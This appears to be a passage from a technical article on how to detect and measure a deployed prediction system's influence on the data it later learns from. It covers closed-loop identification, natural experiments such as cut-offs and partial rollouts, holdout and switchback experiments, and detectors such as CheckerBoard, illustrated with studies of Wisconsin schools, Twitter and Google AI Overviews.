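In many systems, each output changes the situation that the next output responds to. Control engineers call the resulting problem closed-loop identification, which means working out how a process behaves from records made while a controller was steering it. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) notes that such records are common because factories and heating systems depend on their controllers, which are expensive to turn off. Cheng and colleagues treat a digital platform as a controller and its users' consumption as the process.

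Imagine a social network that tries to calm heated topics. Let y(t) be the amount by which interest in a topic exceeds its usual level on day t, and u(t) the change the network makes to the number of posts it shows about that topic. Interest then follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

where a is the share of the excess that would last until the next day by itself and b is the effect of showing more posts. The network shows fewer posts when interest is high, according to the rule u(t) = −k·y(t). Substituting the rule into the equation gives

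y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise

So the logs reveal only the combination a − bk. If k = 0.4, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 give 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. But a = 0.7 and b = 0 also give 0.7, and in that case the posts have no effect at all. The two explanations differ only about what would happen if the network changed its rule. This is the average course of a burst of interest that starts at 100:

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
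|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force, either explanation | 100 | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| Rule removed, posts matter (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Rule removed, posts don't matter (a = 0.7, b = 0) | 100 | 70 | 49 | 34 |

Pelckmans (2010) gives the full set of solutions to a problem of this form in *System Identification, Lecture 8*. In the notation used here, if a and b fit the logs, then so do a + ck and b + c for any number c. The value of k is known from the network's own rule, but Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) point out in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that knowing k does not help. If a were also known, for example from other evidence that 90% of excess interest lasts until the next day, b could be calculated from the logs.

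Some standard methods give a wrong answer here instead of an ambiguous one. Gustavsson and colleagues show that methods based on correlation, which don't require causes to come before effects, can return the inverse of the controller's rule. Since u = −0.4y, the network's analysts would find y = −2.5u and might conclude that showing more posts makes people lose interest. The wrong estimate can also appear to have little uncertainty. In one of Linköping University's exercises, a standard method applied to 10,000 measurements produces a peak in the process's response that comes from the noise and the feedback and that the real process doesn't have.

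### How engineers recover the answer

A small deliberate disturbance is enough to separate a from b. Suppose the network adds a random amount d(t) to its rule each day and records it. Interest then follows y(t+1) = 0.7y(t) + b·d(t) + noise, and the analysts can estimate b from what happens after days with a high or low d. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently varied disturbance always works for a widely used class of linear models. It also gives a method for choosing the disturbance step by step so that its effect on the output stays within limits the operator sets.

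The controller can keep running throughout. In the simple cases that Gustavsson and colleagues analysed, experiments with feedback could be as accurate as those without it if both were allowed the same variation in the output. Their rule of thumb is to use the controller to make the output as steady as possible, then add disturbance until the output varies as much as permitted.

Changing the rule also works. If the network halves k to 0.2 and the logs now give 0.8 instead of 0.7, its analysts have two equations, a − 0.4b = 0.7 and a − 0.2b = 0.8, whose only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. If the posts had no effect, the figure would have stayed at 0.7. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (Battistelli and Tesi, 2015) shows that switching among a finite number of fixed controllers generally makes the unknown parameters identifiable, even when they have infinitely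 many possible values. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) brings the main estimation methods for systems under feedback into one framework.

Sometimes the controller's rule is complicated enough for the analysts to calculate b without outside variation. Suppose the network also reacts to the previous day's interest, so u(t) = −0.4y(t) − 0.1y(t−1). The logs then contain a second coefficient, −0.1b, on y(t−1), which gives the analysts b. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković work out in *Informative data* how complicated a controller has to be for this, and how much outside variation is needed when it is too simple.

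This remedy depends on knowing how much memory the process has. If b = 0.5, the second coefficient is −0.05, but it would also be −0.05 if posts had no effect and people's interest depended slightly on the day before. Gustavsson and colleagues show with a similar example that the data can't be used to determine afterwards whether the system was identifiable. That requires prior knowledge of the process, which is much less reliable for how the public loses interest in a topic than for how a boiler works.

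### More data and better detectors

More logs of the same kind would only make the network's estimate of the combination a − bk more precise. With 100 days of logs, the estimate of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07. With 10,000 days, the standard error would be about 0.007, but a = 0.9 with b = 0.5 would still fit exactly as well as a = 0.7 with b = 0.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this with US census records on income. They simulated outcomes that depended partly on a deterministic model's predictions, then trained a second model on 200,000 of these records, with both the features and the predictions as inputs. The second model put all its weight on the predictions. When they tested it on outcomes under a very different deployed model, its errors were larger than those of a model trained without the predictions. The equivalent mistake for the shops is y = 2.5ŷ, which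 fits the old logs perfectly but forecasts 250 bottles under the new model, when the true number is 400 or 500. When the researchers added random noise to the deployed model's predictions, the same method performed as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment.

A better drift detector can't help either, because any detector is a calculation on the logs. If two worlds produce each possible set of logs equally often, the detector will give each answer equally often in both. For example, if displays influence people in only one of those worlds, a detector that reports influence 90% of the time in that world will also report it 90% of the time in the other.

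### Loops that have settled

A system can influence people strongly and show no drift. In the toy example from *Performative Prediction*, deploying a model that predicted 70% raised the actual rate from 70% to 75%. A model retrained on the new data predicts 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%. Each further round closes three-quarters of the remaining gap between the prediction and the rate, and both settle at about 76.7%.

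This is a stable point, a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to one if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. A monitor whose reference data were collected after the model reached a stable point will show steady data and accurate predictions, although the model is still raising the rate by 6.7 percentage points. The logs would look the same if the rate were 76.7% for outside reasons and the model had no effect. In their survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never give a reason to change the model. A seller whose pricing system has settled on one price is in a similar position.

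A settled loop can also magnify outside changes. If something in the world raises the rate by 3 points, retraining raises the predictions, which raise the rate further, until the total rise is 4 points. A monitor who sees only the start and the end could easily attribute all 4 points to the world.

### Before and after a release

A new release changes the predictions, but it doesn't provide the missing comparison if demand may have changed at the same time. Suppose sales at the shops fall from 5x to 4x in the week when the chain adopts the cautious model. Sales would fall this much if y = 3x + ŷ, but also if displays had no effect and demand fell by a fifth that week, perhaps because the weather turned cold.

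The two equations for the social network also give a unique answer only if *a* and *b* stay the same when *k* changes. If an election campaign began in the week when the network halved *k*, interest might have become more persistent by itself, raising *a* from 0.7 to 0.8 while *b* was zero throughout. One switch gives the analysts two measurements, but if *a* can change, they have three unknowns (*a* before the switch, *a* after it, and *b*).

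Timing can make the cause obvious when an effect is large and sudden, but it works badly for slow effects. If the chain's total sales had never moved by more than 3% in a week during the past two years, a 20% fall in the week of the release would be hard to blame on coincidence. This inference relies on evidence about how fast the world normally changes, which the two measurements lack. If sales had fallen by 20% over a year in which the chain also released many models and gained a new competitor, the dates would provide little evidence about the cause.

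Outside events can also prompt releases. Cheng and colleagues note that platforms retrain their models daily or even hourly, partly to repair those whose performance has suddenly dropped. In such cases, the new model follows soon after the change in the world. If the drink had gone out of fashion and the chain had responded with lower forecasts, weekly records might show both in the same week, and an analyst could blame the fall in sales on the smaller displays it had caused.

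When releases are frequent, they often fall close to outside events by chance. A company that releases a model every two weeks will have a release within three days of about half of all outside events. With daily retraining, every event is close to a release. Timing also helps only if someone notices the connection. Anthropic at first missed the connection between its load-balancing change and the complaints of August 2025.

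Reversing the release gives much better evidence than the release alone. If the chain goes back to ŷ = 2x and sales return to 5x, an outside cause could explain both changes only if it appeared at the release and disappeared at the reversal. Reversal can still miss influence that works through habits, because customers who have stopped buying the drink may not start again when the larger display comes back.

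## Using recorded predictions and natural experiments

The chain of shops couldn't tell from its logs whether displays raised sales, because shops of the same size always got the same forecast. Many real systems treat similar cases differently because they add noise to their predictions, round them, attach labels at a cut-off, or reach only some people. Any of these can provide the missing comparison without a new experiment, if someone has kept the right records.

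### What to log

For each case, the log should contain:

- the features as the model received them
- the prediction that people actually saw, after any rounding or manual override
- the model version
- the outcome and its date
- any random draw that affected the prediction, and the probability of each possible result

Replay can recover a missing prediction if the model was deterministic, but it can't recover an override or an unrecorded random draw.

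A record of what people did with the prediction is also valuable. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on how schools acted on the scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues had to rely on website logins to find out whether schools even looked at them (*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023). About two-thirds of districts logged in each year, but the data began only in 2018, and a district could download all its scores in one visit. If the scores had no effect, nobody could tell from these records whether schools ignored them or gave help that didn't work.

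### Three conditions that make the effect identifiable

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which logs of features, predictions and outcomes are enough to identify the effect of predictions. In each case, the analyst trains a second model on both the features and the predictions, as in their census experiment.

**Random predictions.** Suppose the chain already randomly adds or subtracts 10 bottles from each forecast to protect commercially sensitive data. A shop with 100 regular customers then gets a forecast of 190 or 210. If each bottle on display brings one extra sale (ε = 1), such shops sell an average of 490 bottles with the lower forecast and 510 with the higher one. If displays have no effect, they sell 500 with either forecast.

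Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even slight noise was enough, but they had 200,000 simulated records. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 50 bottles, 2,000 records with noise of 10 bottles give an estimate of ε with a standard error of 0.11. With noise of one bottle, the same precision takes 200,000 records.

The method assumes that the noise is unrelated to anything else that affects sales. It fails, for example, if managers override low forecasts at busy shops. One check is to compare sales in the week before each forecast, which should be the same on average whether the draw was high or low. In some fields there may be no noise to use. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation stops lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

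**Overparameterised models.** Here this means that the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If direct demand is a straight line, cx, and the forecast is curved, say ŷ = 2x + 0.01x², sales are

y = cx + εŷ = (c + 2ε)x + 0.01εx²

Any curve in sales must then come from the forecasts. If the logs show y = 5x + 0.01x², then ε = 1 and c = 3.

This works only if the analyst knows that direct demand is a straight line. If large shops sell disproportionately more because they stand on busier streets, direct demand could be 5x + 0.01x², and displays might do nothing. In one of the experiments, the direct relationship was a small neural network, and the method worked once the deployed network was larger. But the analyst's model used a network of the right small size, which an analyst usually wouldn't know. A simple check is to refit the model while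 allowing a curve in direct demand. If the estimate of ε becomes very uncertain, the original estimate depended on assuming a straight line.

**Discrete predictions.** If the chain rounds 2x to the nearest 100 bottles, a shop with 74 regular customers gets a forecast of 100 and a shop with 76 gets 200. If the forecasts had no influence on sales, the shops would sell 370 and 380 bottles. If ε = 1 and direct demand is 3x, they sell 322 and 428. Two extra customers can't plausibly explain a difference of 106 bottles, so the display must be the cause.

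That conclusion assumes that nothing else changes at 75 customers. If shops above that size also get an extra member of staff, the jump combines both effects. The jump also measures the effect only for shops with close to 75 customers, unless a bottle on display has the same effect in every shop.

In the census experiments, the second model matched one trained on data from the new deployment when the predictions were curved or rounded, as it had with random noise. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated the outcomes to fit their assumptions, so the results are evidence that the methods work when those assumptions hold, and don't show how often that happens. They recommend using such estimates for small, gradual updates to a model, because estimates for predictions far from the old ones depend more heavily on the assumptions.

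### Cut-offs and the Wisconsin schools

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. The Wisconsin system estimated each student's probability of graduating on time as a score between 0 and 1, with a margin of error that was nearly always about 0.03. Students whose score plus the margin was below 0.785 got a "high risk" label. Those whose score minus the margin was above 0.785 got "low risk", and the rest got "moderate risk". The state advised schools to look first at the high-risk students.

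A student just below a cut-off is almost identical to one just above it but has a different label. Let u be the score plus the margin and Y(label) the outcome a student would have with that label. The effect of the high-risk label is then

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785]

Perdomo and colleagues took students within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They did the same for the boundary between low and moderate risk.

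| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

These results are compatible with either no effect or a large one. A difference of 4.8 points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The intervals are wide because very few students are close to a cut-off. The high-risk comparison used fewer than 1% of the roughly 215,000 students in the data.

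The estimate depends on the assumption that, apart from the label, expected outcomes change smoothly across the cut-off. That assumption would fail if staff could lower a student's score past the cut-off to get extra help. Perdomo and colleagues checked whether scores bunched on one side and found no sign of it. Students on the two sides also had similar attendance, family income and other characteristics. Widening the comparison to include students within 0.02 of the cut-off mattered more. It halved the estimate for the high-risk label, to 2.4 points, although the intervals overlap heavily.

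Even an imprecise estimate can help limit how much drift the system could have caused. About 11% of students got the high-risk label. If the label raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the statewide rate would rise by about half a point, and even the top of the interval would give a rise of 1.3 points. A three-point rise in the statewide rate would therefore need another explanation, unless the label helped students far below the cut-off much more than those near it.

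The system's scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, as they would if schools had successfully helped the students it flagged. But among White students with scores of about 0.35, most of the error probably came from the model itself. Around 80% of them graduated, 45 points more than their scores predicted, and an effect of 5 or even 12 points from schools' help can't account for that gap.

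### Yearly retraining

Wisconsin also trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes, so similar students could get different scores in different years. Perdomo and colleagues used this variation to apply the method of predicting from predictions. They trained one model of graduation on the students' features and another on the features plus the system's score and label. If the predictions had influenced graduation, the second model should have been more accurate. The two models were almost equally accurate, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random graduate above a random non-graduate) of 0.862 without the predictions and 0.863 with them.

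This could mean that the system had no influence or, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge, that the yearly models were too alike to provide overlap. Running several years' models on the same students would show how much the scores differed. Schools and the economy also change from year to year, so any link an analyst found between scores and graduation might only reflect a trend. Comparing students within the same year would test for this, but would remove most of the variation that retraining supplies.

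### Partial rollouts and the Reddit study

A release that changes predictions for some people and not others allows a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. This could resolve the earlier example, in which shop sales fell by a fifth in the week of a release, possibly because of the weather. Suppose replaying both models shows that the release lowered forecasts only in cities. If village sales also fell by a fifth, the weather is the more likely cause, but if they held steady, the smaller displays are.

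Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this design in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The summaries draw partly on Reddit discussions, so any effect on Reddit changes material that the system may later use. Reddit communities with adult content served as the comparison group, because Google includes them in its ordinary search results but its policy keeps them out of AI Overviews.

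The study covered 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. It used 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect. Average daily comments per community were:

| Communities | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for AI Overviews | 105.36 | 114.54 | +9.18 |
| Excluded | 32.27 | 28.83 | −3.44 |

The estimated effect is 9.18 − (−3.44) = 12.62 comments a day, or 12.0% of the eligible communities' earlier average. By the same calculation, the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

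The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI Overviews both groups would have gained or lost the same number of comments. This assumption matters a good deal because more than a quarter of the estimated effect on comments comes from the decline in the excluded group. It also matters that the assumption is about numbers rather than percentages. The excluded communities lost 11% of their comments, and if the eligible ones would otherwise have lost 11% too, the effect is about 22% instead of 12%. The estimate for the number of people commenting is less sensitive to the assumption, because that number hardly changed in the excluded group.

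The usual check is whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the linear trend over the seven months before August, but the gap in comments was significantly smaller in May and June than in July. They attribute this to the American launch of AI Overviews in mid-May, which is plausible, but comments in the eligible communities might also have been rising relative to the others for another reason. A sensitivity test gives another reason for caution, because the effect on comments loses statistical significance if the trends diverged after the rollout by more than 30% of their largest divergence before it. For the number of people commenting, the limit is 50%.

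They also tried three false start dates, including that of Reddit's content deal with Google. None produced a significant effect on comments, but each test covered only 30 days on either side of the false date and could have missed a slow change. Interference is also possible. If AI Overviews push ordinary results down the page, the excluded communities may lose visitors, and that loss would look like a gain for the eligible ones in the comparison.

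A later product change provides further evidence. In August 2025, Google launched AI Mode worldwide, which lets people ask follow-up questions instead of reading a fixed summary. Before the launch, communities built around advice, opinions and personal experience had gained about 17 comments a day, compared with 8 for those built around facts. After it, both groups gained fewer than 5 a day. By November, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

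A slow trend in Reddit's popularity would not easily explain a rise after one Google release and a fall after another. Britain's new age checks for adult content, which reached Reddit in late July 2025, don't explain the fall either, because they would probably have reduced activity in the excluded communities and so increased the estimated effect. The direction of the original effect therefore seems fairly credible, but the 12% figure is much less certain.

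### Outside shocks to a system that keeps responding

Some systems have no cut-off and no unaffected group. Cheng and colleagues show that outside shocks can still reveal a platform's influence if the platform responds to them repeatedly, even when its rule is deterministic.

The social network that calms heated topics can illustrate this. As before, y is the excess interest in a topic and u is the change in the number of posts shown. Suppose the network now adjusts gradually, so that today's action depends partly on yesterday's:

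u(t) = −0.4y(t) + 0.5u(t−1)

Two topics have the same interest today, but one was already popular yesterday. If neither had any adjustment before that, their histories are:

| | Interest yesterday | Action yesterday | Interest today | Action today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 100 | −40 | 50 | −40 |
| Topic B | 0 | 0 | 50 | −20 |

The network shows fewer posts about A because it is still reacting to yesterday. If posts have no effect, average interest tomorrow will be the same for both topics. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, average interest tomorrow will be 45 − 20 = 25 for A and 45 − 10 = 35 for B. Dividing the 10-point difference in interest by the 20-point difference in action gives b = 0.5.

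The comparison needs shocks on two days. Yesterday's shock, such as a news story about A, made the network treat the topics differently. Today's shocks brought interest in the topics to the same level so they could be compared. Cheng and colleagues prove that two successive shocks are enough if they are sufficiently varied and the platform responds to them, but that one is not enough in general.

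The crucial assumption is that yesterday's interest affects tomorrow's only through today's interest and the network's action. This could fail if people tire of a topic. If every 10 points of interest yesterday reduced tomorrow's interest by 1 point, A would end up 10 points below B even if the posts had no effect. An analyst can test the assumption by also matching topics on their interest over earlier days and checking whether the estimate of b changes.

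Matching on longer histories makes overlap harder to achieve. Cheng and colleagues matched on past sales using data on American avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018, with each price and sales figure classified as high or low. When they matched on up to three past periods, every sales history occurred with both high and low prices. With nine periods, 26% of the data had histories that never occurred with a high price, so those cases had no high-price cases to compare with.

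### Which design to prefer

Recorded randomness is the best of these sources, because the analyst knows how the predictions came to differ. A cut-off comes next if many cases lie close to it and nobody can manipulate the scores, although it measures influence only near the cut-off. A partial rollout covers more people and often explains drift in a whole population better, but it depends on how the comparison group would have changed. Outside shocks require an assumption about how long people's past behaviour continues to affect them, which is harder to justify. Differences in complexity between the model and the world should be the last resort, because the estimate depends on knowing the form of a relationship the analyst usually has to learn from the same data.

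## Running an experiment to detect the model's influence

If the records contain no useful variation, a system's operators can create some. They choose at random which people or cases get a different output, then compare the groups over the same period. A cold week or an election affects both groups equally on average, so it can't explain a difference between them, and the operators don't need to know what else happened in the world. Deciding what to randomise is the hard part, because people affect each other and many effects build up slowly.

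### Long-running holdouts

A holdout group is useful for detecting influence that works through habits, because people can stay in it for months or years. They can keep the old model, or go without a model if the goal is to measure the system's whole influence.

When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of users to keep the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalised timeline. In Canada in 2020, users with the personalised timeline were 43% more likely to see posts from Liberal legislators and 167% more likely to see posts from Conservative ones.

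Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that these figures probably understate the effect, because people in the holdout still saw posts that users of the personalised timeline had shared. Twitter also kept changing the system, partly by using the differences between the groups to improve its ranking. A holdout like this measures the combined influence of many versions, and the latest version may behave differently. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) found in simulations that retraining a model changed the direction in which it pushed its data.

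### How large a holdout has to be

Suppose 20% of the news app's readers open a sensational article on a typical day, and the operators keep n readers on the old model. If the rest of the readership is much larger than the holdout, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the baseline rate of 20%. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With n = 100,000, the square root is 0.00126, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.35 percentage points. That difference would be 0.50 points if the comparison group also had only 100,000 readers. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many readers.

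The length of an experiment can matter more than the number of readers in it. If the new model adds 0.02 points a week by changing readers' habits, the difference takes about four months to reach 0.35 points. After four weeks it is only 0.08 points, and detecting it then would require a holdout of about 2 million readers. Finding no difference in a short trial is therefore weak evidence against slow influence.

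### When people affect each other

The calculation assumes that one reader's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. When it does, this interference biases the comparison between the groups. Suppose the new recommender raises a figure by 6 points among the readers who use it, and the articles they share raise it by 2 points in the holdout. The operators then measure an influence of 4 points instead of 6, and may attribute the holdout's 2-point rise to the world.

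Interference can also exaggerate an effect. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a retailer that tests a promotion system on some of its products. The promoted products take sales from the others, so the gap between the two groups is larger than the gain to the retailer.

One remedy is to assign whole communities to a system, so that most people who affect each other get the same one. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a German employment service that tests a model in randomly selected job centres, and a navigation company that tests one only in San Francisco. The job centres make the better experiment because something else could easily change in a single city during the trial.

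The price is precision, because people in the same community tend to change together. If each community has m members and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 members per community and a within-community correlation of only 0.019, the design effect is 20. The 100,000 readers then give as much information as 5,000 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.35 to about 1.6 points. Detecting a difference of 0.35 points again would require 2 million readers in the holdout communities. Assignment by community also does not remove interference that crosses community boundaries, such as the response of the news app's publishers.

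### Switching a whole region back and forth

In a ride-hailing app, drivers and passengers across a city compete with each other, so no group within the city is isolated. Bojinov and colleagues recommend treating the city as one unit and switching it between the old and new systems at random times. Engineers call this a switchback experiment.

Its main problem is carryover, when the system's effect continues after the switch. Suppose a new fare system adds 5 completed rides in the hour when it is on and another 5 in the next hour, because drivers take time to move. Leaving it on permanently would add 10 rides an hour. The measured effect depends heavily on the schedule:

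| Schedule | Extra rides per hour when on | Extra rides per hour when off | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly alternating hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A coin toss every hour | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Alternating days | 9.8 | 0.2 | 9.6 |

With alternating days, leaving out the first hour after each switch gives the correct answer of 10. But two weeks contain only 14 days, compared with 336 hours, and an estimate based on few switches is imprecise. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends alternating by day if carryover is strong, and switching frequently if carryover is weak and neighbouring periods tend to have similar random errors. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) randomizes the length of each stretch and looks for the best distribution of lengths.

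Using many cities or products at once recovers some precision. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs that randomly assign each unit to a system, independently of the other units, at each switching point. When there are few units, the paper recommends keeping equal numbers of them on each system.

Switching works for effects that fade within hours or days. Bojinov and colleagues say that the effect of surge pricing in ride-hailing typically disappears after one or two hours. A taste for sensational news that takes months to form would persist through every switch, so it would mostly not show up in the comparison.

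### Small random changes to outputs

Operators can also add noise to individual outputs, as the chain of shops did when it added 10 bottles to its forecasts or subtracted 10 from them. The news app could randomly swap two articles that its model scores almost equally. Readers would hardly notice, and the operators would learn whether an article's position affects clicks.

This design suits systems that make many decisions with quick outcomes. It reveals little about habits if each person gets a new random change every time, because everyone ends up with much the same mix of changes. To measure a habit, the operators would have to give the same person the same change for months, which amounts to a holdout.

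### The CheckerBoard detector

Experiments like these usually measure the effect of a particular change. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed the CheckerBoard detector to test more generally whether predictions influence which cases arrive later. It has three steps.

1. **Force the predictions.** The detector divides the range of one feature into regions and ignores what a model would predict. With two regions, it might predict class 1 for every case in the upper region and class 0 for every case in the lower one. After a fixed number of cases it swaps the two predictions, and it keeps swapping them after each period.
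2. **Measure how the density of cases changes.** The detector compares the first 100 cases in each period with the last 100. For each class, it calculates how much more or less common correctly predicted cases became, and does the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
3. **Test the difference.** At the end, a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, checks whether the changes for correct and incorrect predictions differ. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

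Suppose approving a creditworthy applicant encourages similar people to apply. While the detector approves everyone with a high income, creditworthy high-income applicants become more common. After the swap, it approves low-income applicants instead, and creditworthy low-income applicants become more common. If rising wages were making high-income applicants more common, that growth would continue after the swap. It would count towards correct predictions before the swap and incorrect ones after it, so its effects would tend to cancel out.

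Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases with periods of 1,000, and repeated each setting 50 times. In most simulations, correct predictions set off a self-fulfilling loop. Longer periods generally made the model's influence easier to detect, because it had more time to build up.

The detector worked well despite outside drift. In one test, the researchers suddenly moved all the clusters of cases to new places, which made detection much worse only when it happened more than once per period. In another, the clusters moved gradually and detection hardly changed. But a cluster that moves from one region to the other within a period can still cause a false alarm or hide real influence. The operators therefore need periods long enough for influence to build up but short compared with the time outside changes take, and they may not know how fast either happens.

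False alarms were also more common than the test's 1% level implies. Testing two classes at that level should give a false alarm in about 2% of runs, but the detector reported influence in 0% to 20% of the runs that had none, depending on the experiment. One possible reason is that the correct and incorrect shares of a class add up to 100%, so one falls whenever the other rises, but the Mann-Whitney test treats them as independent. A monitor could set a better threshold by simulating many streams without influence.

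Gower-Winter and colleagues also added influence to three existing datasets. The detector nearly always found the influence in the water quality and loan data, except at the weakest strength. It failed at every strength in the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. At that rate, a window of 100 cases contains 0.17 frauds on average, so there are usually none to count.

### Comparison with ordinary drift detectors

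The researchers compared CheckerBoard with two widely used drift detectors. ADWIN tests for a change in the average of a stream of numbers, and here it monitored the feature. DDM monitors a model's errors and raises an alarm when they increase. Both ran alongside a simple model that predicted class 1 for positive values of the feature and class 0 otherwise.

ADWIN detected all but the weakest influence and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM missed the influence in every setting because it signals drift only when the error rate rises. The model's error rate fell, since the model was making the cases it classified correctly more common. Anyone who monitors only accuracy could miss a self-fulfilling loop for the same reason.

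But like other ordinary detectors, ADWIN can't tell the model's influence from outside drift, and it can be hard to confirm that drift occurred at all. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows that what a detector finds depends on which stretches of data it compares, and that operators can rarely check whether an alarm is correct. If retraining after an alarm improves accuracy, that doesn't confirm the alarm, because retraining on recent data often helps anyway.

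CheckerBoard needs control of most of the predictions, which seriously limits its practical use. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the simple model handled a random quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the model handled half. The model had quickly pushed the data to a stable point, leaving little further change to detect. So the method is better suited to a trial before launch than to a system that has been running for years.

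### A later detector and a test on real data

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a simpler test of whether predictions influence outcomes, which needs no trained model. It assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then uses a chi-squared test to compare how often each outcome occurs in the two groups. Both groups run at the same time, so outside drift affects them equally.

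They also give a formula for the number of cases in each group. If the outcome happens with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, then

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For rates of 20% and 22%, this gives about 3,190 cases per group. But a trial of this size would miss the effect about half the time, because its test statistic reaches 3.841, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, only on average. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 6,500 cases per group.

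The test can prove influence but can't rule it out. If a prediction raises the rate for some people and lowers it equally for others, the two experimental groups will have the same overall rate.

Makowski and colleagues knew of no public dataset with confirmed model-induced drift. Gower-Winter and Krempl found none made to study a model's influence on outcomes, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

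The effect was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data. Discarding most of the records without clicks let the test work with smaller samples, but the site would still have to show just as many items. The false alarm rate was at most about 4% in the full women's data, but the evidence that those data contained no influence came from the same test. Position on a page is also a limited substitute for a prediction about a person. The study shows that the test can run on real records, but there is still little evidence of how well it detects influence from predictions in practice.

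### Wrong outputs, stale holdouts and leaks

Forced predictions lead to harmful mistakes. A coin toss between two classes is wrong half the time, so a lender that used one would approve many people who can't repay. The harm from a holdout is less obvious, but its members lose whatever benefit the new system brings.

The old model used for a holdout also becomes outdated. After two years, the news app's old recommender may handle new topics badly, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect its age. Some readers will leave because of these failings, and those who stay are no longer a random sample. The operators should keep counting everyone they originally assigned whose outcome they can still observe, including those who left. Starting a new holdout each year while keeping part of the old one would help show how much the model's age matters, although the new members would bring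 habits they formed using the main system.

A model can also influence the cases held out from it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider a holdout set of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors who see scores for their other patients may learn what raises them and apply that knowledge to the holdout patients too. Assigning doctors instead of patients to the two groups would reduce this influence, but the estimates would be less precise, as with any assignment by group.

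### Experiments in high-stakes uses

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a holdout. Their example is a score that predicts the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. As with the hospital's phone calls, a new score trained on those women would underestimate the risk for similar women. A holdout limits the harm to a small group, whereas a misleading score affects everyone.

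The researchers estimate that the best holdout would be about 10,000 women out of 400,000 over five years. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population. The estimate of the best size relies on synthetic data about how the score improves with more training records. The holdout is meant for training the next score, and it would be too small to detect the present score's average benefit. That benefit is about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on their figures, and the smallest difference detectable with 10,000 women is about 0.4 points.

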